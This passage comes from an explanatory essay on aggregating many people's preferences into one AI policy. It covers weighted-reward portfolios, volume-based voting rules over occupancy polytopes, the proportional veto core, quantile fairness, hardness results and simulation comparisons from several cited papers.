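2. Train a policy for one weighting at a time, and skip any weighting that the existing policies provably cover.
3. Remove policies that the others make unnecessary.

The second stage works because the best achievable score is a convex function of the weights, so between two weightings it can't rise above the straight line joining their scores. Suppose the developer has trained policies for weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 on the seven, getting A, B and C with scores of 1, 0.6 and 1. At a weight of 0.75, the best possible score is at most 0.8. A already scores 0.75, so the developer can tell without further training that its regret is at most 0.05. After these three runs, the developer knows that regret is at most 0.08 at every weight, although it is actually zero.

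For $d$ rewards and tolerances $\mu$ and $\alpha$, the theorem guarantees that, for every weighting, some policy in the portfolio scores at least

$$(1-2\mu)\,\text{opt}(w)-3d\alpha R_{\max}-2\mu f_{\max}$$

Here $\text{opt}(w)$ is the best possible score, $R_{\max}$ is the largest total size of the rewards under any policy, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest penalty. The number of policies is at most

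$$d\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

This bound is very loose. With two rewards, $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, it allows 557 policies and a shortfall of 20% plus $0.06R_{\max}+0.2f_{\max}$. By a simpler argument, 18 evenly spaced weightings would keep regret below $0.06R_{\max}$, with no percentage shortfall. The special grid gives a better bound only when the additive tolerance is extremely small.

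The experimental results are more encouraging. The table shows the largest shortfall from the best score on held-out weightings, as a percentage of that score. The baseline kept the same number of policies but chose their weightings from an evenly spaced grid.

| Rewards | Weightings in the grid | Policies computed | Policies kept | Shortfall, PALM | Shortfall, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
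| Brevity, helpfulness | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.00% | 1.0% |
| Four quality and safety scores | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

In the last row, the search needed about a dozen training runs instead of nearly 15,000. The experiments in the two middle rows used multi-objective decoding, so they required no new training. The same five policies from the last row did only moderately worse on weightings of all 19 scores from that reward model.

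PALM had an advantage in these comparisons because it could compute more policies than it kept. With more than two rewards, the baseline also picked its weightings from the grid at random. In the three-reward test, the baseline's shortfall rose from 4.5% with four policies to 13.7% with five. When the researchers applied PALM's search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid, the result matched the 0.04% in the second row, but they computed 12 policies instead of eight. They also tuned the tolerances without enforcing all the theorem's conditions, so the guarantee may not apply to these portfolios.

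### Attributes are not people

The language-model experiments of Kim, Lee, He, Li, Wang, Maghsudi and their colleagues all use rewards for attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and brevity. None maps a Pareto front over rewards estimated from particular people's choices. Weighting people's rewards, unlike weighting attributes to suit one user, determines how much influence each person has over everyone's policy.

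A map of trade-offs between attributes can sometimes also cover trade-offs between people. If each person's reward is a weighted sum of the same attributes, any weighted sum of people's rewards is too. But the maps allow only weights of zero or more, so they can't represent the rewards of people who dislike an attribute. In the ten-person example, seven people like bluntness, three dislike it, and everyone likes clarity. A map of bluntness and clarity would contain A and B, but no weighting with a positive weight on at least one attribute would select C, which the three prefer. To include C, the developer would have to allow negative weights or add "not blunt" as a separate attribute.

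## How can people vote over infinitely many policies?

Voting doesn't require putting people's rewards on a common scale, because it uses only each person's ranking of the policies. A developer could in principle list every deterministic policy, rank them by each person's expected return, and apply an ordinary voting rule, but the list would be far too long. The environment Alamdari and colleagues used for their tests has 243 states and six actions, which gives about $10^{189}$ deterministic policies, and there are infinitely many random ones. They therefore treat policies as points in a geometric shape. Instead of counting the policies a person ranks below a given policy, they measure how much of the shape those policies fill.

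### Policies as points

The shares $d(s,a)$ that make up a policy's occupancy measure can't take just any values. They must satisfy

$$d(s,a)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)=1,\qquad \sum_a d(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\,|\,s',a')\,d(s',a')\ \text{ for every } s$$

where $P(s|s',a')$ is the probability of moving to state *s* after taking action *a′* in state *s′*. The last condition gives the *flow equations*, which require the system to enter each state as often as it leaves. If later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the flow equations become

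$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\,|\,s',a')\,d(s',a')$$

where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state *s*. All these conditions are linear, so the solutions form a shape with flat sides, the occupancy polytope.

Suppose the town's ambulance waits in either the north or the south, and every hour it stays or moves to the other side. This gives four shares, two for staying and two for moving. The flow equations require the ambulance to move south as often as it moves north. The four shares must also add up to one, which leaves two numbers free, so the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are always waiting in the north, always waiting in the south, and switching sides every hour.

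Each person's return, the sum of their rewards weighted by these shares, is a linear function on the polytope. We can also read a policy back from a point, using

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}$$

If the ambulance spends 60% of its hours staying in the north, 20% staying in the south and 10% moving in each direction, it is in the north 70% of the time and leaves in one in seven of those hours. For a state the system never visits, the formula would divide by zero, so Alamdari and colleagues make every action equally likely there.

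With long-run averages, recovering a policy from a point in the polytope can fail at the edge. For example, at one point the ambulance spends half its time staying in the north and half staying in the south, and never moves between them. Under the policy recovered from that point, the ambulance never leaves the side where it started. Choosing a nearby point with a tiny share of moves avoids the problem, as does discounting.

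### Ranking a policy by volume

On a finite ballot, an option's rank depends on how many other options a voter places below it. The continuous counterpart is the *volumetric rank*. If $\mathcal O$ is the occupancy polytope, person *i*'s rank for a policy with return *v* is

$$F_i(v)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\{d\in\mathcal O:\ \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)R_i(s,a)\le v\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal O)}$$

A rank of 0.9 means that a point drawn uniformly from the polytope has a 90% chance of being no better for that person. For a triangle, "volume" means area. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses one definition for both finite lists and polytopes, measuring the share of candidates in a list and the share of volume in a polytope.

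Changing the scale or zero point of someone's rewards doesn't affect these ranks, because the set of policies that person likes no better than a given policy stays the same, and so does its volume.

The ten-person example has one state and three actions, so its polytope is the triangle of probabilities $(p_A,p_B,p_C)$. Each of the seven gets a return of 1 at corner A, 0.6 at B and 0 at C. The policies that give them a return of exactly *v* lie on a line across the triangle.

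If *v* is at most 0.6, this line cuts off a smaller triangle at corner C, containing the policies that are no better for the seven. It crosses the side from C to A a fraction *v* of the way along, since the return rises from 0 to 1 on that side, and it crosses the side from C to B a fraction $v/0.6$ of the way along. The small triangle's share of the area is the product of the two fractions. If *v* is larger, the line cuts off a triangle of *better* policies at corner A instead, with sides that are fractions $1-v$ and $(1-v)/0.4$ of the originals. So

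$$F(v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{v^2}{0.6} & \text{for } 0\le v\le 0.6\\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{(1-v)^2}{0.4} & \text{for } 0.6\le v\le 1\end{cases}$$

The three have the same values with A and C swapped, so their function is the same and both groups rank B at 60%.

| Policy | Return of each of the seven | Their rank | Return of each of the three | Their rank | Total of ten ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 7.00 |
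| 25% A, 75% B | 0.70 | 78% | 0.45 | 34% | 6.44 |
| Always B | 0.60 | 60% | 0.60 | 60% | 6.00 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 0.50 | 42% | 0.50 | 42% | 4.17 |
| Always C | 0 | 0% | 1 | 100% | 3.00 |

With three responses, the rank of B always equals its value on the 0-to-1 scale, so people who valued B at 0.9 would rank it at 90%. On an ordinary ballot listing only A, B and C, they would rank B second whatever its value between 0 and 1. A ranking of all the mixtures also shows where B falls between a person's best and worst responses. Like rescaled rewards, it doesn't show whether one person has more at stake than another.

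### Plurality, approval and Borda

Under *plurality*, a person votes for a policy only if it gives them their highest possible return. In the example, A wins with seven votes. This rule doesn't use volume, and it is very strict when a policy covers many states, because a policy that is ideal for someone in every state but one still doesn't get their vote. In the tests of Alamdari and colleagues, plurality served one person perfectly and ignored almost everyone else.

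Under *α-approval*, a person approves every policy they rank at $\alpha$ or higher, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At $\alpha=0.9$, people approve only their top tenth of policies, and at $\alpha=1$ the rule is the same as plurality. In the example, all ten people approve B if $\alpha$ is at most 0.6. Above that, the two groups have no approved policy in common, so no policy can get more than seven approvals.

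There are usually many winners. At $\alpha=0.8$, the seven approve any policy that gives them at least 0.717. These policies include always answering A, which gives the three nothing, and a mixture of 29% A and 71% B, which gives them 0.42. Alamdari and colleagues recommend choosing a Pareto optimal winner, but both of these are Pareto optimal. In their tests they broke ties by the highest total return, which again requires a common scale. With rewards between 0 and 1, the rule with this tie-break switches from B at $\alpha=0.6$ to A at $\alpha=0.61$.

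Dong and colleagues let each voter decide which options are acceptable, instead of assuming that everyone approves the same share of options. This is a more natural meaning of approval, but the developer has to ask people what they would accept, because comparisons between responses don't show it.

The *Borda* rule chooses the policy with the highest total rank:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i F_i\big(J_i(\pi)\big)$$

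In the example, A beats B by 7 to 6. A policy that answers B with probability *q* and A otherwise scores $7-q^2$, so no mixture of the two does better than A. If everyone instead valued B at *m*, where *m* is at least 0.5, the score would be $7+(10m-7)q^2$, and B would win whenever *m* was above 0.7. The Borda count, which pooled reward models follow, would still put A first at $m=0.9$.

Raising a person's return also raises their rank, so a Borda winner is always Pareto optimal without a tie-break. But small concessions add little to a Borda score. A policy that answers B half the time gives the three people half the return of always answering B, but only a quarter of the rank, 15% instead of 60%.

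People can also gain by lying. If the three claim to like B as much as C, they appear to rank B at 100%, and B wins by 7.2 to 7. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that no reasonable rule of this kind is strategyproof. They expect manipulation to be hard when a system infers rewards from people's behaviour, because a manipulator would have to work out which actions lead to a useful reward function. This is less reassuring for RLHF, where the three would only need to choose between B and C at random to seem to like them equally.

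### Why measure all policies equally?

Volume gives equal weight to equal-sized parts of the polytope. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this follows from neutrality, the usual requirement that a voting rule ignore the names of the options and so count each one the same.

They also give an example in which uniform weights go wrong. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and ninety-nine voters like only 0 while one likes only 1. Those two points have no volume, so a natural extension of Borda ignores them and may choose a number that nobody likes. This can't happen on the occupancy polytope. Returns there are linear, so a person who likes A best also likes policies that almost always answer A, and those policies have volume.

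A milder version of the problem remains, because the volume depends on which responses the developer lists. Suppose the list contains two extra copies of C. A random mixture then answers with C or one of its copies 60% of the time on average. The seven now rank B much higher, at 94%, and the three rank it much lower, at 22%. B's Borda total rises from 6 to 7.2 and it beats A, although nobody's rewards have changed. The seven would also now approve B at $\alpha=0.9$.

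Chooi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to options that matter more, for example in proportion to people's total utility. But that requires non-negative utilities with a meaningful zero, so the result would again depend on where each person's zero point is set.

### Finding the winner is hard

Counting votes is easy with a short list of candidates, but Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding the plurality winner over the occupancy polytope is *NP-hard*. This means that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient solution. Approximating the winner is hard too. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy with much more than $1/\sqrt n$ of the winner's votes when there are *n* people. Under a slightly stronger assumption, this limit falls to about $1/n$, which is no better than training for one person alone.

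The proof starts from the *maximum independent set* problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a network with no line between any two of them. Each point becomes a person, and each line becomes a state with two actions, one for the person at each end. A person gets a reward of 1 when the policy chooses their action. A policy is ideal for someone only if it always chooses their action on every line that touches them, so one policy can be ideal for a whole group exactly when no two people in it share a line. The most votes any policy can get is therefore the size of the largest independent set.

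For α-approval, they prove NP-hardness whenever $\alpha$ is above 7/8. This proof uses *MAX-2SAT*, the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy as many conditions of the form "*x* or *y*" as possible. Each variable becomes a state, where the policy chooses between "true" and "false". Each condition becomes three people, one for each way of satisfying it:

- one wants *x* true and *y* true
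- one wants *x* true and *y* false
- one wants *x* false and *y* true

Up to a constant factor, a person's return is the sum of the probabilities the policy gives to their two preferred settings, so it lies between 0 and 2. Under a random policy, the two probabilities are equally likely to be any point in the unit square, and their sum exceeds 1.5 only in a corner triangle with an eighth of the area. A person who approves only policies ranked above 7/8 therefore needs a sum above 1.5, which requires both probabilities to be above one half. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 then makes the condition true. At most one of the three people can approve, because any two of them disagree about a variable. Any true-or-false setting that satisfies the condition is also ideal for one of them, so the highest number of approvals equals the highest number of conditions that can be true together.

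In both proofs, the action has no effect on which state comes next. The difficulty therefore arises even without planning ahead, and it also affects a chatbot that answers many unrelated prompts. With a single prompt, the plurality winner is easy to find, since the developer only has to count how many people like each response best.

The approval winner is easy to find when $\alpha$ is low. There is always a policy that everyone ranks at $1/e$ (about 37%) or higher, so for any $\alpha$ up to that level the winner has everyone's approval. Once the developer knows what return each person needs in order to approve, a linear program finds such a policy. In the ten-person example, this works for $\alpha$ up to 60%. The theorems don't establish how hard the problem is in general for $\alpha$ between $1/e$ and 7/8.

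Alamdari and colleagues left the complexity of Borda open, and it appears to be open still. They suspect that it is NP-hard because of the shape of the rank functions. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem in geometry, implies that the density of policies at each level of return rises to a single peak, or *mode*, and then falls. A person's rank therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising faster and faster up to the mode and then more slowly. Udell and Boyd show in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* that maximising a sum of such curves is NP-hard even to approximate. The difficulty comes from the lower part of the curve, where giving one person a lot and another almost nothing can be better than giving both a little, so an algorithm has to work out which people to favour.

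That result doesn't prove Borda is hard, because it allows any S-shaped curves, while the curves in Borda all come from the volume of one polytope. Borda can be approximated better than plurality. If everyone ranks a policy at *q* or higher, its total rank is at least *qn*, and no total can exceed *n*. The policy that everyone ranks at 37% or higher therefore gets at least 37% of the best Borda score. By the same argument, B in the example gets at least 60% of the best score, and B actually gets 86%.

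### Computing it anyway

NP-hard problems are often manageable at moderate sizes. Alamdari and colleagues write α-approval as a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, let $t_i$ be the return that person *i* ranks at exactly $\alpha$. The program is

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal O,\,z}\ \sum_i z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)R_i(s,a)\ \ge\ t_i\,z_i,\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\}$$

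Setting $z_i=1$ counts person *i*'s approval but requires the policy to be one that person *i* approves of, while setting $z_i=0$ drops this requirement. The program is practical because it needs only one yes-or-no variable per person, however many states there are.

The Borda program replaces each smooth rank curve with a step function. It divides returns into steps of size $\varepsilon$ and gives each person a yes-or-no variable for every step, so steps of 0.1 require ten variables per person. When a policy reaches return $k\varepsilon$ for a person, the program adds the rank gained between $(k-1)\varepsilon$ and $k\varepsilon$ to its score. Coarse steps can distort the scores, because the program rounds returns down and a small drop in return can cause a large drop in rank. With steps of 0.25, B's return of 0.6 counts as 0.5, and its total falls from 6 to 4.2.

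The policy with the highest Borda score is much easier to find if it gives everyone at least the return at the mode of their curve. Above that point every curve is concave, so the total is too, and convex optimisation finds the maximum efficiently. This condition fails in the ten-person example, where the mode is 0.6 for both groups and B is the only policy that gives everyone that much. The convex method would therefore return B, although A has the higher Borda score.

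This affects how to interpret the tests by Alamdari and colleagues, because they computed Borda with the convex method, further simplified to a linear program. They note that the Borda policies were fairly even-handed, although the rule isn't designed for fairness. Requiring everyone to reach their mode may explain part of that. The staircase program doesn't have this restriction, and neither does Udell and Boyd's algorithm for sums of S-shaped curves. Their algorithm uses *branch and bound*, which repeatedly splits the range of possible solutions and discards parts that provably can't contain the best one. Its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

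All these methods require measuring volumes to get the rank curves. The simple formula for the ten-person example came from a triangle, and polytopes with hundreds of dimensions rarely have such simple formulas. Randomised algorithms can approximate a polytope's volume in polynomial time. To find the return that a person ranks at 90%, the developer can measure the volume below a return of 0.5, then try a higher or lower return, halving the remaining range each time. Ten measurements narrow the return to within 0.001.

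In practice, Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies, calculated each person's return from every policy, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's returns. For ten people in the environment with 243 states, this took up to two hours with 20 processes running in parallel. Each voting rule then took less than ten minutes to run. With that many samples, the standard error of a rank measured directly from them is below 0.1 percentage points. The fitted curve adds further error, especially near the highest returns, where there are few samples.

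The developer also has to be careful about how to sample random policies, because drawing random action probabilities in each state isn't the same as drawing points uniformly from the polytope. For example, suppose a northern resident cares only about how often the ambulance is in the north, and a policy keeps it there 75% of the time. The resident prefers this policy to 87.5% of the polytope by area. If the developer instead draws the two probabilities of moving uniformly between 0 and 1, the resident appears to prefer it to 83.3% of policies.

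Alamdari and colleagues say the approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions. The developer must also know the transition probabilities, because the flow equations depend on them.

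## Can a fair policy be guaranteed without comparing rewards?

Plurality, approval and Borda choose the policy with the most support, so they can leave a minority with nothing. The proportional veto core and quantile fairness instead guarantee people a minimum rank for the chosen policy. The proportional veto core protects groups in proportion to their size, and quantile fairness protects each individual equally. Both use only each person's ordering of policies, and a developer can compute both efficiently.

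### A veto for every group

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that any x% of voters should be able to veto x% of the candidates. The *proportional veto core* is the set of candidates that no group can veto. *Computing the Proportional Veto Core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2021) gives an example where 60 people rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Each group is large enough to veto one option, so the 60 veto *c*, the 40 veto *a*, and *b* remains. Whether *b* is the right result depends on what the group is choosing. Ianovski and Kondratev suggest that *a* might make a more effective president, but that *b* is the better meeting time because most people can attend.

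Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one candidate. With any more veto power, groups would sometimes veto every candidate.

When there are few candidates, a small group may have no veto. A group of *k* people out of *n* can veto $\lceil mk/n\rceil-1$ of *m* candidates, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the ballot in the ten-person example lists only A, B and C, the seven can veto two responses and the three can veto none, so A wins. Voting over mixtures fixes this, because the three can then veto 30% of the triangle's area.

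Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, extended the idea to continuous sets. They were studying how participants can train one shared model without pooling their private data. Alamdari and colleagues apply the same definition to the occupancy polytope $\mathcal O$. A group $S$ blocks a policy $\pi$ if

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}\{\pi'\in\mathcal O:\ J_i(\pi')>J_i(\pi)\ \text{for every } i\in S\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal O)}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{|S|}{n}+\varepsilon$$

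where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. For a group whose members all agree, this amounts to a minimum rank. Ignoring the tolerance, seven like-minded people out of ten can block any policy they rank below 70%, and the other three can block any policy they rank below 30%.

Suppose a policy answers B with probability $q$ and A otherwise. The seven rank it at $1-0.4q^2$ and the three at $0.6q^2$. Neither group blocks it if

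$$1-0.4q^2\ge 0.7\quad\text{and}\quad 0.6q^2\ge 0.3$$

so $q$ must be between 71% and 87%. Mixed groups can't block these policies, because no policy is better for members of both groups. The seven block everything on the other side of the front, between B and C. The core therefore contains the Nash policy, with 75% B, but neither the utilitarian choice, A, nor the max-min choice, B. The seven rank B at only 60%, which is less than their numbers entitle them to.

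The Nash policy isn't always in the core. The table shows how often each rule answers B at different minority sizes. Each rule answers A the rest of the time.

| Share who like C best | Veto core | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13–16% B | 2.5% B | B |
| 10% | 41–50% B | 25% B | B |
| 30% | 71–87% B | 75% B | B |

The veto core gives small minorities more than Nash welfare does. In this example, a minority smaller than about 27% could veto the Nash policy.

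The core is also less sensitive than the max-min objective to one person who is hard to please. Suppose the eleventh person from the earlier discussion of Rawls joins, who gets a reward of 0 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.3 from C. The max-min policy then answers C 57% of the time. The core changes less. Its policies answer B between 74% and 95% of the time and never answer C, because the newcomer adds one vote to the objections the three people already have to A.

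### Finding a policy that nobody can veto

The proof that the core is never empty also provides an algorithm. People take turns removing the policies they like least among those that remain, and each person removes slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume. After everyone has had a turn, a little volume is left, and every policy in it belongs to the core.

To see why, suppose a group $S$ could block one of the surviving policies. There would then be a set of policies, making up at least $1-|S|/n+\varepsilon$ of the volume, that everyone in $S$ prefers to the survivor. People remove only policies that they like no better than the ones they leave, so this set doesn't overlap with what the group removed, which is almost $|S|/n$ of the volume. If each person removes $1/n-\varepsilon/(n+1)$, the two shares add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

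Each removal is a single straight cut through the occupancy polytope. The developer uses binary search to find the return $v_i$ at which the cut removes the right volume, then adds the constraint $J_i(\pi)\ge v_i$. This search takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ volume estimates per person. The remaining region always has flat sides, and a linear program picks the final policy from it. The developer also has to check that errors in the estimates haven't removed the whole region.

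The order of turns affects the result. If the seven go first in the example, the algorithm ends at about 87% B, the worst policy in the core for them. If the three go first, it ends at about 71% B, the worst for the three. The group that goes first uses vetoes on policies that either group would remove, such as a mixture of 60% A and 40% C, while the other group can save its vetoes for policies that only it would remove.

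A fairer procedure lets everyone veto at the same time and speed. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) describes rules of this kind for ordinary elections. In the ten-person example, removing area continuously in this way ends at about 76% B, very close to the Nash policy.

Ianovski and Kondratev found an efficient algorithm that computes the whole core for a finite list of candidates. Chaudhury and colleagues say that, as far as they know, existing algorithms of this kind don't extend to continuous sets. A developer can therefore find a policy in the core but can't easily show people all the other policies in it.

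Neural networks have no convenient polytope, so Chaudhury and colleagues used a finite set of candidates in their tests. They trained a model in the standard way, then created each variant by moving the model a step in the direction that most improved it for one participant. The participants then took turns removing their least favourite variants. In one test, 100 participants trained an image classifier on photographs they had rotated by different angles. In the most varied setting, every participant liked the chosen model at least as well as 85% of the candidates, compared with 79–81% for three other methods. But total utility differed by less than 0.4% between the methods, so a higher rank among such similar models may make little practical difference.

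### Weaknesses of the veto core

The core protects groups whose members want similar things. Someone with unusual tastes is a group of one among $n$ people, so the core guarantees them a rank of only about $1/n$, which is almost zero in a population of a million.

Choosing from the proportional veto core can also lower total welfare. Rossi considers elections in which each voter prefers the candidates closest to them and the best candidate has the smallest total distance from the voters. With *m* candidates, a member of the core can have a total distance up to $2m-1$ times the smallest possible, or 19 times with ten candidates. The best rules that don't use chance keep this worst-case ratio, called the distortion, to 3. They can do so by weighting candidates by their first-place votes instead of equally. The result concerns finite lists of candidates, but it is a reason to worry about veto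 rights over a huge set of mostly bad options.

Equal weighting also makes the core depend on which responses the developer lists. If the developer adds two more copies of C in the example, the three rank B at only 22% and can veto it. The core then consists of policies that answer B most of the time and C between 13% and 33% of the time, although nobody's rewards have changed.

People can also gain by lying. If the seven claimed that B was worth only 0.5 to them, the upper end of the original core would fall from 87% to 77% B. Ianovski and Kondratev show that in ordinary elections, a voter who expects the worst outcome in the core can efficiently find a lie that helps them.

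Another objection is that people can veto policies they would accept. Dong and colleagues give a finite example in which almost everyone approves of almost every candidate, but nobody approves of the only candidate in the core. In their version, the *disapproval veto core*, nobody can help block an option they find acceptable. If each of the seven accepted any return of at least 0.6, they could no longer block B, and the core would range from answering B 71% of the time to always answering B. This version requires asking people what they would accept, and it gives them a reason to claim that few options are acceptable.

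### A minimum rank for everyone

A policy is *q-quantile fair* if everyone ranks it at $q$ or higher. Yakov Babichenko and colleagues introduced the idea in *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023), where people divide indivisible items and compare the division with a random one. Their main guarantee depends on the Erdős Matching Conjecture, an open problem in combinatorics. Alamdari and colleagues prove, without relying on a conjecture, that some policy always gives everyone a rank of at least $1/e$ (about 37%), which is twice as strong as the earlier guarantee.

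The proof uses the *centroid* of the occupancy polytope, which is the average of all its points. An inequality that Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 limits how unevenly a flat cut through the centroid can divide a convex shape. In $d$ dimensions, each side has at least this share of the volume:

$$\left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^d\ \ge\ \frac1e$$

The most uneven cut of a triangle runs parallel to one side and cuts off a smaller triangle with sides two-thirds as long and 4/9 of the area.

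Each person's return is linear on the polytope, so the policies that give them the same return as the centroid lie on a hyperplane through the centroid. The policies that are no better for them than the centroid fill one side of this hyperplane. By Grünbaum's inequality, that side has at least $1/e$ of the polytope's volume, so the person ranks the centroid at $1/e$ or higher. The same argument applies to everyone, however many people there are and whatever their reward functions are.

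No better general guarantee is possible. Suppose there is one state with $\ell$ actions, and $\ell$ people each dislike a different action and are equally content with all the others. Under any policy, at least one person's disliked action has a probability of $1/\ell$ or more. The policies that are no better for that person choose the action at least as often, and they fill at most a copy of the polytope shrunk by a factor of $1-1/\ell$. The person's rank is therefore at most

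$$\left(1-\frac1\ell\right)^{\ell-1}$$

which equals Grünbaum's bound for a polytope with $\ell-1$ dimensions. Alamdari and colleagues use a different example, in which each person likes only one action, but it doesn't reach the bound. With three actions, an even mixture gives everyone in that example a rank of 56%, not 44%. Their theorem is still correct, because the example with dislikes proves it.

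The centroid is a poor policy to deploy because it doesn't depend on what people want. In the ten-person example, it answers A, B and C a third of the time each. Everyone ranks it at 47%, below B at 60%. Even if all ten people had the same favourite answer, the centroid would give that answer only a third of the time.

Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the highest $q$ that some policy can guarantee to everyone:

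1. Pick a value of $q$ and find the return that each person ranks at exactly $q$.
2. Use a linear program to check whether any policy gives everyone at least that return.
3. Try a higher $q$ if one does and a lower $q$ if none does, halving the remaining range each time.

In the example, $q=0.5$ requires a return of 0.55 for everyone, which B provides, but $q=0.75$ requires 0.68, which no policy can give to both groups. The search ends at 0.6, with the policy of always answering B. Several policies can share the highest $q$, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest total return, which is Pareto optimal. Comparing total returns again requires a common scale, but this choice can't push anyone below the guaranteed rank.

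This *max-quantile* rule is the max-min objective applied to ranks instead of returns. It isn't affected by the scale or zero point of anyone's rewards, and the hard-to-please newcomer doesn't change its choice, since that person ranks B at 67%. But it ignores group sizes. It would choose B even if only one person in a million preferred C to A, and the seven would veto B under the proportional veto core. A developer has to decide whether a large group is entitled to a higher-ranked policy than a single dissenter.

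A policy that everyone ranks at $q$ or higher gets at least a fraction $q$ of the best Borda score, so the search also finds an approximate Borda winner.

### Monitoring five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested the max-quantile rule, but not the veto core, in a simulation inspired by food inspection and pest control. Each of five warehouses is normal, risky or having an incident, which gives $3^5=243$ states. At each step, the policy can inspect one warehouse or none, so there are six actions. An inspection returns a warehouse to normal. Without an inspection, a normal warehouse becomes risky and a risky one has an incident, each with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 per step.

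Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses and receives a large penalty when one of them has an incident that the policy isn't attending to. Everyone also receives a small penalty for each inspection. One version has five people who each care about one warehouse, and the other has ten people who each care about a random subset.

The table shows averages over ten random instances of each version. Each person's returns were first rescaled to run from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best. The *Gini index* measures inequality and is zero when everyone gets the same. Higher Nash welfare is better.

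| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Max-min | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five people, max-quantile and Borda were practically tied, and both gave far more equal results than the utilitarian rule, which almost ignored one person. With ten people, max-quantile had the lowest inequality, but its Nash welfare was slightly below that of Borda and both approval rules. Those differences of about 0.03 are only slightly larger than the standard errors of 0.020 to 0.026.

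The comparison puts the utilitarian and max-min rules at a disadvantage because they used raw rewards, while the scores used rescaled returns. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of people, so one person's penalties could be up to 20 times as large as another's in the first version and 40 times in the second. People with large factors dominated the utilitarian sum, and the max-min rule tended to count them as the worst off.

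This is a reasonable test of what happens when a developer trusts rewards on arbitrary scales. It doesn't show that ranking policies by volume is better than rescaling rewards, because the researchers didn't run the utilitarian and max-min rules on the rescaled returns. Max-min on those returns would, by definition, give the worst-off person at least as much as any rule in the table, and maximising the product of the returns would give the highest Nash welfare. Both take much less computation than half a million random policies and a fitted rank curve for each person.

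The scores also rely on the assumption that rescaled returns are comparable between people, which the volume-based rules were meant to avoid. If one person's penalties really were 20 times as important as another's, a policy that gave that person more of the inspections might be fairer.

### An equal say instead of an equal outcome

The veto core and quantile fairness judge a policy by how much people like it. In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) argue that fairness also requires giving everyone equal influence over the decision. They cite psychological research on fair process, including an example of a woman who won her traffic case but left court angry because the judge hadn't heard her evidence.

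In a *bandit*, a type of decision problem with one state, a system repeatedly picks one of several options and each person gets some reward from it. A policy for a bandit is *procedurally fair* if we can divide its probability into $N$ equal shares, one per person, so that each person's share goes entirely to their favourite option or options. Like the volume-based rules, this definition doesn't compare rewards between people. It also ignores how each person ranks the options below their favourites.

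In the ten-person example, the only procedurally fair policy answers A 70% of the time and C 30%, just as random dictatorship does. It therefore has the same drawback of leaving the three worse off than the Nash policy would, without making the seven better off. The three rank it at only 15%, so they could veto it under the proportional veto core.

Caiata and colleagues accept this kind of loss. They give the example of two children in a car, one of whom always gets the second-best seat while the other alternates between the best and the worst. The first child may be just as well off on average but never sits in front. They also measure how far other policies fall short by adding up how much of each person's share a policy can cover. By this measure, always answering A scores 0.7 and always answering B scores 0, even though B gives each of the ten people at least 0.6.

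An example from one of the paper's proofs shows how much return a person can lose when everyone has an equal say. One person values two options at 1 and 0.99, and the other values them at 0 and 1. An equal say means choosing each option half the time. Compared with always choosing the second option, this raises the first person's return from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts the second person's from 1 to 0.5.

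The average loss of total reward was much smaller in simulations. Across 7,776 random problems with two to ten people and two to ten options, procedurally fair policies achieved 97% of the highest possible total reward. Policies that maximised the total covered 78% of people's shares, and those that maximised Nash welfare covered 82%. But in many of these problems, each person had several tied favourites, which makes it easier to satisfy everyone's share with the same few options. In a test with 50 real voters' rankings of four options, the procedurally fair policy achieved 90% of the highest total. The Nash policy achieved 99% and covered 76% of people's shares.

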